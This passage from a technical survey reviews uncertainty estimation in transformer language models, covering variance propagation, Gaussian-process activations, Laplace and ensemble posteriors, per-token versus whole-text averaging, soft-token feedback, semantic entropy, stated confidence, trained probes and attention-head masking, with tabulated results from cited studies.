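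Li and colleagues tested a limited version by keeping the covariances between attention values. The time per image rose from 4.4 to 14.7 milliseconds, while accuracy and calibration barely changed. Only two blocks of their model were uncertain, so errors from dropped correlations had little chance to build up across layers. *Kalman Bayesian Transformer* (2025) also keeps covariances in the forward pass. It then updates the weights with a backward pass, but has no exact formula for the covariances when that pass goes through activation functions.

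Correlations between activations and weights can matter even more. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied robot controllers that build up an action in many small steps, using the same weights each time. Suppose a weight has variance 1 and each of T steps adds 1/T of its value to the action. The action's final variance is 1, because the same error repeats at every step. An earlier method, BayesDiff, treats the weight's error as independent at each step, which gives a variance of T × (1/T)² = 1/T. On a small test problem with 100 steps, BayesDiff's estimate was 1/46 of the variance found by sampling. The paper's method tracks the covariance between the action and the weights, and its estimate was within 1% of the sampled variance.

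A language model also reuses its weights at every token, but tracking the same covariance would take far more memory than in the robot method, which works with a short list of action values and puts a posterior only on the last layer. In a language model, the covariance between a vector of 4,096 entries and an adapter of 4.48 million weights would take 37 GB per token.

A low-rank covariance keeps this link with less memory. It restricts the uncertainty to r directions in weight space, and derivatives give how far each direction moves every activation. With r = 10, storing these movements takes 0.67 GB in the 8,192-token example. The covariance between any two entries, in the same token or in different ones, is the sum of the products of their movements over the r directions. This accounts for errors that tokens share, correlations at residual connections and uncertain attention scores, but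 only to first order.

Standard FlashAttention doesn't return the derivatives this propagation requires. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Channel Match*, wrote a kernel that returns the attention output and its derivative together, using nearly the same memory as ordinary attention. They used it to speed up a 3D-shape generator with 4 billion weights, but propagating uncertainty this way needs the same operation.

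Low-rank propagation would save little time over Monte Carlo sampling, because each direction takes roughly as much work as another pass. Ten directions would take about as long as ten samples. The first-order approximation is also poor when attention is very uncertain. In the example where "she" could refer to the nurse or the doctor, it gives an output variance of 1.0, while the true variance is 0.39.

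## Has propagation worked in a model that generates text?

No published experiment appears to have carried variances through a language model while it wrote text. The largest test of single-pass propagation seems to have used Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion weights, only to score passages that people had already written. Other tests used GPT-2 as a classifier and a tiny transformer that balances a pendulum. Generation adds a difficulty that all these tests avoid, because each chosen token becomes a fixed input to the next step while the same uncertain weights produce every token.

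### A random function in place of the activation

The Llama test used the activation-based method of Bergna and colleagues, which keeps the weights fixed and makes the activation function φ uncertain. They run a reference text through the trained model and record the vectors z that enter φ at a chosen layer. They then replace φ with a Gaussian process, a random function whose values they fix at the recorded points.

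The process starts with φ as its prior mean, and its "observation" at each recorded point is φ(z) itself. A Gaussian process corrects its mean in proportion to the gap between the observations and the prior mean. Here that gap is zero everywhere, so the mean remains φ for every input and the model's predictions don't change. Only the variance depends on the recorded points:

σᵢ²(z) = kᵢ(z, z) − kᵢᵀ Kᵢ⁻¹ kᵢ

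Kᵢ holds the kernel between each pair of recorded points, and the vector kᵢ holds the kernel between those points and the new input. The kernel for entry i is

kᵢ(z, z′) = cᵢ² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

With a single recorded point at distance r, the variance is cᵢ² (1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)). It grows with distance, as in Chen and Li's method, and ℓ sets the distance scale. Bergna and colleagues use the median distance between pairs of training inputs for ℓ and the standard deviation of entry i for cᵢ, so the method needs no labels or further training.

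Millions of recorded points would make Kᵢ far too large to invert. Bergna and colleagues therefore group the points into clusters, keep only the cluster centres, and use the 50 centres nearest to each new input. Using 50 centres instead of all of them can only raise the Gaussian process's variance, so the approximation is conservative. The later layers then propagate the variance with the delta method and the fixed-attention rule. If a later layer also has a random activation, it adds its own variance to the propagated variance.

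Because every entry shares the same ℓ, each entry's variance is cᵢ² times a common factor (ignoring a small constant added for numerical stability). The layer therefore supplies one new piece of information per token, the distance of the whole vector from the reference text.

### What the Llama test measured

Bergna and colleagues recorded about 12 million vectors per chosen layer from 96-token passages of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The task was to tell held-out WikiText passages from passages of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They removed the extra spaces around punctuation in WikiText because these would have made the task trivial.

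At each position, they took the 512 most likely tokens, drew 512 sets of logits from the propagated Gaussian and split the entropy into its aleatoric and epistemic parts. They scored each passage by averaging the epistemic part over its positions. They compared this score with the ordinary model's entropy, computed at the temperature that best separated the two collections on the test passages themselves. No real system could choose its temperature that way, so this baseline is an upper limit on what rescaling the logits can do. The epistemic score outperformed the baseline once the method used about 1,000 cluster centres or more.

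A Laplace approximation of the last layer did no better than chance. Bergna and colleagues found that its estimated curvature was close to zero. With zero curvature, the Laplace formula returns the prior variance for every weight, so the posterior variance contains nothing learned from the data.

The test is weak evidence that uncertainty can be carried through a whole transformer. In the experiment that varied the number of centres, the random activation was at layer 27, apparently the last of the model's 28 blocks if the count starts at zero. If so, its variance passed through at most one attention step before reaching the logits. When Bergna and colleagues tried the random activation at different layers, later layers generally worked better, and performance dropped noticeably in the middle of the network.

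The result also provides little evidence that the score can identify wrong answers. Bergna and colleagues note that OpenWebText is probably familiar to Llama and is unfamiliar only relative to the recorded Wikipedia text. A high score therefore means that a text is unlike the recorded text, even if the model learned the material thoroughly from other sources. A false sentence in the style of an encyclopaedia, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", could lie close to the recorded vectors and get a low score.

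In the image experiments, the method made a classifier of handwritten digits better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but less well calibrated. The AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing rose from 0.919 to 0.976, while the expected calibration error (ECE) on the digits rose from 0.005 to 0.016. For the language test, it would also be useful to compare the method with the distance to the nearest cluster centre without propagation, since the variance is itself a function of such distances.

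### GPT-2 and a pendulum

Li and colleagues tested Streamlining on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, with a Laplace posterior over the feed-forward layers of its last four blocks. They fine-tuned the model on three tasks with two possible answers each: answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC), and judging whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC).

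| Task | Accuracy, 50 samples | Accuracy, linearized network | Accuracy, Streamlining | ECE, 50 samples | ECE, Streamlining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 60.6% | 67.8% | 62.2% | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| WiC | 51.1% | 63.0% | 50.0% | 0.097 | 0.024 |
| MRPC | 66.5% | 72.0% | 41.6% | 0.080 | 0.109 |

The figures don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that Streamlining "systematically outperforms sampling" here. Always giving the more common answer would score about 62% on BoolQ, 50% on WiC and 66% on MRPC, so neither method learned anything useful by this measure. Streamlining's average loss was 0.694 nats on WiC and 0.706 on MRPC, slightly worse than the 0.693 nats from giving each answer a 50% probability. Its low ECE on WiC is what we would expect from a model that is about 50% confident and right half the time.

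The drop on MRPC is odd, because Streamlining's mean logits equal those of the mean network, and the linearized version of the same network got 72%. The final softmax probably caused the drop. If the formula there shrinks each logit separately according to its own variance, instead of shrinking the gap between them, it can reverse the prediction. For example, logits of 3 and 2 with variances of 30 and 1 become 0.84 and 1.70.

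*Kalman Bayesian Transformer* (2025) uses a task further from language, in which the network outputs the force needed to keep a pendulum upright on a cart. The network has two layers, two attention heads and vectors of 16 numbers. The transformer stays frozen and only the final linear layer becomes Bayesian, so no uncertainty passes through attention.

After training on one pendulum, the model had to adapt to another ten times as heavy and ten times as long. It received 400 examples, storing only one at a time, and after each one it adjusted every weight in proportion to that weight's covariance with the error. It balanced the new pendulum more often than models retrained the ordinary way with a memory of 10 to 50 examples. In a separate test with noisy training data, the predicted variance rose with the noise and matched it best when the noise was large. This test mainly measures aleatoric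 uncertainty, and the paper includes no experiment on text.

### What choosing a token discards

A classifier can report its uncertainty and stop, but a text generator has to pick a token, look up its embedding and continue. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and the system writes "Sydney". The next step receives the same stored vector it would receive if a user had typed the word. The model may then predict a full stop with low variance, which is correct for that token but doesn't measure whether the city was right.

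Variances in the cached keys and values only describe how uncertain weights affect the processing of the word "Sydney". To assess its answer, a system also has to store the earlier distribution separately, because that distribution shows how close the model came to writing something else.

Random token choices also make it harder to see epistemic uncertainty in the model's internal vectors. Across several generated answers, a late hidden vector differs partly because the answers contain different words. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) argues that this variation can build up from token to token until it dominates the variation due to the weights. The argument assumes a narrow posterior and a network that amplifies differences in its input, so the effect may not always occur.

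### The same weights write every token

The second difficulty remains even if the system records every distribution. Suppose the posterior contains two equally likely weight settings, one that always produces "aa" and one that always produces "bb". Averaging the probabilities of whole texts gives each of these texts a probability of one half. Averaging afresh at each token gives "a" and "b" a probability of one half each at every position, regardless of the earlier tokens.

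| Text | One weight setting for the whole text | Averaging afresh at each token |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| ab | 0 | 0.25 |
| ba | 0 | 0.25 |
| bb | 0.5 | 0.25 |

No plausible version of the model would ever write "ab", yet averaging afresh gives it a probability of one quarter. In the notation of Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, the first column is an expectation of products and the second a product of expectations:

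E[ p(y₁ | w) · p(y₂ | y₁, w) ]  and  E[ p(y₁ | w) ] · E[ p(y₂ | y₁, w) ]

Averaging afresh at each token also overstates the epistemic uncertainty. It counts 0.69 nats at the first token and another 0.69 at the second. But learning which of two equally likely settings is right provides at most 0.69 nats in total, and the first token already reveals the right one.

Variance propagation has this flaw whenever it starts from the same weight variances for every token and produces a separate distribution for each. To do better, it would need the covariances between logits at different positions, which the low-rank covariances described above could provide to first order.

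*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* does something similar for a finished text. It takes the average probability of the tokens and calculates how much that average would vary with the weights. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two token probabilities, and every weight has independent uncertainty of the same size, the variance is proportional to

¼ ( ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + 2 g₁ · g₂ )

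The last term accounts for the shared weights. If both tokens depend on the weights in the same way, the variance is twice what it would be without that term. One backward pass computes the variance for a text of any length. However, the method assumes that all weights are equally uncertain instead of using the posterior, so the result measures sensitivity to the weights but ignores which of them the training data constrained.

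### Updating on the words already written

With a handful of sampled weight settings, the two-token problem has an easy correction. After each token, multiply the probability of each setting by the probability it gave to that token, and rescale:

p(w | y₁) ∝ p(w) · p(y₁ | w)

After an "a", the setting that writes "aa" has all the probability, so the next token is certain to be "a". The shift is smaller if one setting writes "a" 90% of the time and the other 10%. A first "a" then raises the first setting's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of a second "a" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Averaging with the original equal weights would give 0.5.

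Updating on the first token is ordinary Bayesian learning if a person wrote it, because the token is new evidence about the language the model predicts. But a token the system chose itself is not evidence about anything outside the system. Suppose the system draws at random between the two settings that answer "Canberra" and "Sydney", and writes "Sydney". Updating then moves all the probability to the setting that answers "Sydney", and the epistemic uncertainty falls to zero. If the system had drawn "Canberra", all the probability would have moved to that setting instead.

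Reweighting is still useful for writing because it keeps a sentence that begins with one weight setting's answer from continuing with the other's. But it doesn't show how far to trust the sentence. That has to be calculated from the original posterior, under which the finished answer in this case still has a probability of one half. Drawing one weight setting and keeping it for a whole answer also gives consistent text, and repeating this with new draws shows the disagreement between settings, but this is Monte Carlo sampling and requires a full run for every answer.

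Malinin and Gales compared reweighting with averaging afresh in ensembles of ten translation models and of six speech recognisers. For translation, the table gives BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better). For speech, it gives the share of wrong words.

| Method | English to German, BLEU | English to French, BLEU | Clear speech, errors | Harder speech, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
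| One model | 28.8 | 45.4 | 5.6% | 14.7% |
| Ensemble, averaging afresh | 30.1 | 46.5 | 4.2% | 11.3% |
| Ensemble, reweighting | 29.9 | 46.3 | 4.5% | 12.6% |

Averaging afresh did slightly better than reweighting throughout, despite being wrong in the two-token example. Malinin and Gales suspect that it suits their search procedure, which builds a sentence one token at a time. That can't be the whole explanation, because averaging afresh also gave higher probability to the correct transcripts of the harder speech, and scoring a given transcript involves no search. Its loss there was 0.48 nats per token, compared with 0.58 for reweighting.

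Another likely reason is that reweighting soon puts nearly all the weight on one model. If one model's log probability is higher than another's by 0.1 nats per token, then after 100 tokens its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large. The ensemble then loses the benefit of averaging, even if the favoured model is only slightly better on this text and worse on the next.

Reweighting harmed the uncertainty estimates more. Malinin and Gales used the epistemic part to rank the ensemble's own outputs by quality, and scored the ranking on a scale from 0% (useless) to 100% (perfect). Switching from averaging afresh to reweighting lowered the score from 27.3% to 15.9% for English-to-German translation and from 54.2% to 25.9% for recorded meetings. This fits the argument above, because the ensemble had chosen the words in these outputs itself.

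Total uncertainty ranked outputs better than the epistemic part in both cases, at 45.8% and 66.8%. The epistemic part was more useful for detecting unusual inputs. When the English-to-German system received French sentences, it often copied them with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower than on normal English, and it detected the French sentences with an AUROC of at most 0.27, where 0.5 is chance. A measure of disagreement between the models reached 0.80. So when a model generates text, uncertainty about its weights can help detect unusual inputs even if its outputs are confident, although this evidence comes from ten separately trained models and not from propagation.

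### Feeding back a mixture of words

Another response to the loss at each token is to avoid a complete choice. In place of one embedding, the next step receives a weighted average of several. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, do this without retraining. They still draw a token and print it, but the weight of token i in the next input is

wᵢ = ( H pᵢ + (β + 1 − H) yᵢ ) / (β + 1)

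pᵢ is token i's probability, yᵢ is 1 for the drawn token and 0 for the rest, and β is a constant. H is the entropy of the prediction divided by its largest possible value. Zhuang and colleagues derive the formula from Bayes' rule, with the prediction as the prior and the drawn token as an observation. They apply the rule to the mixing weights, not to the weights of the network.

On four models with 27 to 49 billion weights, the method raised accuracy in mathematics, programming and science by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Zhuang and colleagues present the method as preserving the model's uncertainty, but they measure accuracy rather than calibration. The amount preserved can also be small. When the model is split evenly between two words in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, H is only 0.06, and with β at 1 the drawn word keeps 98.5% of the weight. Feeding back the full distribution without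 the extra weight on the drawn word mostly lowered scores, cutting QwQ-32B's average from 72.9% to 61.0%. *CoTS* (2026) likewise warns that repeated mixtures can make a frozen model's text unstable or repetitive, and blends them with the drawn token.

Even a full mixture is a single vector with no variance, not a distribution. The model's response to the average of the vectors for "Canberra" and "Sydney" need not equal the average of its responses to the two cities. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*. A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, fills in some and repeats. Kawamura and colleagues put mixtures in the remaining blanks and compared the next predictions with two references. The first averages the probabilities the model would give after each possible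 word was filled in, which is the correct way to average over the words. The second averages the logarithms of those probabilities and rescales the result.

| Model | Distance from averaged probabilities | Distance from averaged logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.210 | 0.041 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| LLaDA-2.0 mini | 0.220 | 0.084 |
| Dream | 0.057 | 0.012 |

All four models behaved more like the second reference. Averaging logarithms amounts to averaging logits, which made the mean network overconfident in the earlier example with two weight settings. A mixture therefore tends to give overconfident predictions wherever the candidates differ in how certain they make the next word.

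That same tendency may be why mixtures improve the text. Kawamura and colleagues asked for two words after a prompt that allowed "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". Predicting each word separately made "Harry Wars" the most likely result, and mixtures shifted the probability towards "Harry Potter". This resembles the "ab" problem but has a different cause, because the weights are fixed here and the error comes from predicting the two words independently.

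### Sampled weights in a working generator

Posterior sampling has gone further than propagation in generating text. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) replaces the feed-forward units of small next-token models with random ones and gets informative uncertainty measures from repeated runs. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) uses Dream-7B, a diffusion model with 7 billion weights, and also tests one with 8 billion.

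One system places a Laplace posterior over low-rank adapters on the query and value matrices of the model's last few layers. The adapters are untrained and have no effect on average, so the posterior is centred on the released model. At each step, the system averages the predictions of ten sampled adapter settings and fills the blanks with the lowest entropy first. The queries vary between samples, so the attention patterns do too. The system averages afresh at each step, giving the ten settings equal weight throughout instead of updating their weights as it generates text. It ranks the blanks by total entropy rather than by its epistemic part.

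Jiang and Park measured confidence in a finished answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, each taken when the system filled that blank. The table shows their results with the settings that gave the best calibration. "Entropy order" uses the ordinary model's entropy, without a posterior, to choose which blanks to fill.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, posterior | ECE, ordinary | ECE, entropy order | ECE, posterior |
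|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 57.6% | 56.7% | 0.292 | 0.290 | 0.163 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9% | 55.1% | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2% | 76.9% | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
| Sudoku | 97.6% | 97.4% | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 18.9% | 27.8% | 0.665 | 0.601 | 0.257 |

The posterior for HumanEval came from MBPP's training data, so some of the benefit carried over from one set of programming problems to another. On GSM8K, though, entropy order alone produced most of the improvement and the higher accuracy, 78.2%.

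The confidence scores remain poor guides to which answers are right. On MBPP, the Brier score fell from 0.319 to 0.256, which is still worse than the 0.245 from giving every answer 57% confidence. On Countdown, the Brier score was 0.228, worse than the 0.201 from a constant confidence. The comparison also omits temperature scaling, which might have removed much of the same overconfidence. The width of the prior in this method acts partly like a temperature, because half of each adapter gets its variance from the prior alone.

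Making more of the network uncertain didn't reliably help. With only one uncertain layer, the method reached 58.4% accuracy on MBPP with an ECE of 0.147, both better than the result in the table. On HumanEval, ten samples took 17 to 22 minutes with one uncertain layer and 29 to 53 minutes with four, compared with 13.4 minutes for the ordinary model. Ten samples from a single late layer can therefore add less time than one pass of full variance propagation, which typically doubles or triples the running time.

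## What do output-only confidence estimates miss, and what do they get right?

Output-only estimates can be good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC above 0.9 in some recent tests, and they need no distribution over the weights. But they can't show how much the answer would vary under other plausible weights. Researchers have tried to recover some of that information by rewording questions, training models to predict their own accuracy, and perturbing a model's internal values. Hardly anyone has compared these methods with variance propagation.

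### Token probabilities and temperature scaling

The simplest score is the probability the model gave to its own answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It takes no extra computation, but it falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 3 tokens scores 0.73 and one of 12 tokens scores 0.28. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead removes this effect. Both scores still cover only one wording of an answer. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Canberra" 0.4, it gives the city 0.9, which neither score measures.

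Written reasoning causes a different problem, because once a model has written several steps that lead to 12, the token "12" is almost certain to follow, even if one of the steps is wrong. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with 1 to 9 billion weights on school mathematics problems, selected so that half of the answers were right. The probability of the answer tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.484, which suggests that average confidence was about 98%.

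Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant T, corrects the overall level of confidence. T is usually the value that gives the correct answers in a held-out set the highest probability. Logits of 4 and 0 give the leading answer a probability of 0.98 when T is 1, and 0.88 when T is 2. In the earlier tests on BERT and Llama-2, temperature scaling often removed more than half of the calibration error. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that such calibration comes from outside the model. The held-out answers supply it, so T may not suit other kinds of questions.

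With two options, a single temperature can't reorder questions by confidence. If g is the gap between the two logits, confidence in the leading option is

1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

This rises with g for every positive T, so the question with the larger gap always keeps the higher confidence. With three or more options, the order can change. For example, if one question has logits of 2, 0 and 0 and another has logits of 1, 0 and −20, their leading answers have probabilities of 0.79 and 0.73 at T = 1, but 0.58 and 0.62 at T = 2. The order changes because the first question has two plausible alternatives to the leading answer and the second has only one, and the calculation uses no information about the weights.

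### Agreement among sampled answers

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is designed to keep differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. As Gillis and Trappenberg describe it, the system samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, according to a separate language model trained to judge entailment. The score is the entropy over the groups.

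Suppose five of ten answers are "Canberra", three are "The capital is Canberra" and two are "Sydney". The entropy over wordings is 1.03 nats. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2, which lowers the entropy to 0.50 nats. Related methods compare each pair of answers for similarity instead of grouping them. Of these, Deg is essentially the average dissimilarity, and EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings.

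Sampling also helps with written reasoning, because the model generates each chain of reasoning from scratch. If one chain ends in 12 and another in 15, the disagreement shows the model's uncertainty, whereas the probability of "12" given the reasoning that led to it stays near one.

### Stated confidence

A system can also ask the model to state its confidence. In a variant called P(True), the system shows the model its own answer and asks whether the answer is true. The reply is more generated text, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* stresses. A model trained on human writing has learned how people express confidence, which needn't match how often they are right.

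Training can tie the number to accuracy. In 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a probability, using the squared error between that probability and the outcome. If an answer is right with probability a and the model states v, the expected error is

a (1 − v)² + (1 − a) v²

If a model's answer has probability a of being correct and the model states confidence v, the expected squared error is a(1 − v)² + (1 − a)v², which is smallest when v = a. If a is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.21 and stating 1 gives 0.30, so overstating confidence increases the expected error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this argument and adds that prompting alone doesn't consistently remove overconfidence. However, the model may lack the information to estimate a.

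### How well these scores rank answers

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 scores on models that answered without writing out any reasoning. The table gives some of its results on HumanEval and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Score | TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B, AUROC | TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B, AUROC | TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B, ECE | HumanEval, Qwen3-4B, AUROC |
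|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.217 | 0.475 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.512 | 0.471 |
| Deg | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.378 | 0.483 |
| Stated confidence | 0.577 | 0.731 | 0.201 | 0.658 |
| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.535 | 0.636 |

Ou and colleagues ranked Deg and EigV best overall, averaging over seven measures and several models, but individual results differed widely. On TriviaQA, EigV scored 0.815 with Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.618 for the probability of the answer, but with Qwen3-4B it scored 0.09 lower than the probability of the answer. On programming problems, neither agreement between samples nor the probability of the answer did better than chance.

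P(True) ranked answers best on TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B but had the worst calibration in the table, though a fitted curve could correct that. The comparison with stated confidence isn't quite even, because asking for a confidence apparently changed the answers. Averaged over all levels of coverage, 60% of the answers with a stated confidence were right, against 48% for semantic entropy, even though stated confidence ranked its answers slightly worse.

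Stated confidence does much better in newer and larger models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.790 and 0.765 for agreement with three further samples.

The test was small, with eight errors by one model and nine by the other. Meyer and colleagues also checked by hand only the answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, so their corrections could only raise the models' measured accuracy. Three samples allow only four levels of agreement, which produces many ties. Still, in six of the 17 errors, all three extra samples repeated the same wrong answer, so more samples would probably not have exposed those errors.

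Confidence was also less reliable in longer text. DeepSeek wrote 100 claims about 20 people and attached a confidence to each. Average confidence was 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for claims it contradicted, though it contradicted only five.

### What one output distribution leaves open

A model's output probabilities can produce good rankings because they often reflect what the model has learned, but they don't determine its epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier examples with two weight settings, the average prediction was always an even split between two answers, but the epistemic uncertainty differed. With that average, epistemic uncertainty can range from 0, if both settings predict an even split, to 0.69 nats, if each gives all its probability to a different answer.

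We learn even less from an ordinary run, because its output comes from one set of weights instead of an average over the posterior. Suppose the run gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99, and its output has an entropy of 0.06 nats. If an equally plausible set of weights gives "Sydney" 0.01, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.64 nats, more than ten times the entropy of the output.

Sampling more answers doesn't remove this limit, because all the samples come from the same weights. Even an unlimited number would reveal only one network's distribution over meanings. With a single weight setting, all the entropy of that distribution is aleatoric under the entropy formula. The members of a deep ensemble have different weights, although Li, Qiang and colleagues call repeated sampling a variant of deep ensembles.

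*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) traces what else is lost on the way to the output. A token's vector after each layer is a sum, which no longer shows how much each attention head or feed-forward step contributed. The final normalisation discards the vector's length. Softmax discards any constant added to all the logits, and grouping answers by meaning discards their wording. Each stage can therefore carry no more information than the one before it.

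Two questions put to a small Qwen2.5 model illustrate what output-only confidence estimates miss and what they get right. On a mathematics problem, the sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, but the hidden vector lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On a question of opinion, the token probabilities spread over many phrasings of the same view, so grouping answers by meaning was the better choice.

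Examining a network's hidden vectors can therefore recover signals that the output has lost, but it doesn't provide a posterior, because every hidden vector in an ordinary run comes from one set of weights.

### Asking again in different words

The argument about a single output distribution applies to one prompt. A system can get several distributions by rewording the prompt, and then compare the answers. The model is likely to give the same answer across rewordings if the fact appeared in many forms in the training text, but it may not if it learned the fact from a single sentence. Disagreement between the answers can therefore indicate weak evidence.

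Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues made this argument more formally in 2024. They put one of the model's own answers into the prompt and ask the question again. Suppose a model divides its probability evenly between Canberra and Sydney, then gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever city the prompt mentions. The mutual information between the two answers is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If the true answers to repeated questions are independent, this dependence must come from gaps in what the model has learned. For "She ordered a cup of", a model that has already learned how often people order tea should hardly change its prediction after one order is added to the prompt.

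Checking how a model's output changes when text is added to the prompt can separate cases that have the same initial output, so output-only methods can detect some epistemic uncertainty. But this depends on the model updating rationally on the added text. If the model simply copies that text, the method would indicate high epistemic uncertainty even about facts the model reliably gets right without it.

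Variation between prompts also has other causes. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded only the request for a confidence score, so the evidence for the answer did not change. The score still moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If a model gives the same false answer to every version of a question, rewording the question does not reveal the error.

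### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would assign to the correct option. They added a low-rank adapter and a linear probe. The probe takes the dot product of the final hidden vector with a learned vector and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories left out of training.

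The correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training and 0.73 for the probe's output after training. Some of that gain may come from replacing a written number with a probe, but the improvement appeared in every model and on every dataset.

Yax and colleagues then checked whether the models had learned to predict accuracy or only something correlated with it. They measured output consistency with *MedBayes-Lite*'s confidence formula, which gives 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when all options are equally likely. Consistency and accuracy differ sharply when a model is reliably wrong. If it puts 95% of its probability on one wrong option out of four and divides the rest evenly among the other three, its consistency is 0.82 and its accuracy is 0.02.

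On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the test topics were new, it correlated 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Its confidence on the medical questions never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, although its accuracy was far lower on many of them because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

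The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence tracked consistency rather than accuracy. Confidence began to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later, and the accuracy tracking did not carry over to new subjects.

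This limits what training can contribute. Close to the labelled questions, the model learns how often it has been right, information that its output probabilities don't contain. Epistemic uncertainty should increase further from the data, but there the score mostly reproduces a quantity that anyone with the option probabilities can calculate without training.

In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden vectors of a single run. They found that these probes carried over to new kinds of question better than probes trained to predict accuracy. Such a probe saves the time needed for sampling, but it misses the same errors as semantic entropy.

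*Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Mannering and colleagues, 2024) measures how quickly a token's hidden vector settles towards its final prediction as it passes through the layers. Slow convergence was associated with uncertain predictions, and the measure showed potential for separating right from wrong completions of idioms. Idioms are a narrow test because most have one familiar ending.

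### Switching off attention heads

In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) look for confident answers that depend on only a few attention heads. Many heads do overlapping work, so a model should still give a well-supported answer when some of them are disabled.

The model writes its most likely answer. Then, in one layer about 60% of the way up the network, the method deletes each attention head's output with probability 0.15 and recomputes the probabilities of the same answer. It does this for 40 random sets of deletions. The layers below the chosen one don't change, so they need to run only once. Each token's score is the mutual information between which heads are deleted and the prediction, the same formula as for epistemic uncertainty. The method lowers the score when the competing tokens are similar, such as "sleep"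 and "sleeping", and then averages the token scores over the answer.

Kim and colleagues tested four models on three datasets where the answer depends on a supplied passage. For comparison, they also tested the models on TriviaQA without a passage, so the models had to recall the facts. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one.

| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA, from memory |
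|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Head masking | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Across the four models and three passage-based datasets, the best version of the method matched or beat the strongest alternative in 8 of 12 cases, but its lead was statistically significant in only three of them. It was significantly worse in the other four cases.

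The method is most useful among confident answers. On BabiQA, 16.0% of the more confident half of the answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues discarded the half of these answers that were most sensitive to masking attention heads, which cut the error rate to 5.6%. Discarding the same number by entropy cut it to 9.2%. On CoQA, head masking cut the error rate from 13.6% to 7.2%, while entropy cut it to 10.8%. The score added little outside this group, and combining it with the usual confidence and entropy didn't improve the overall risk-coverage curve.

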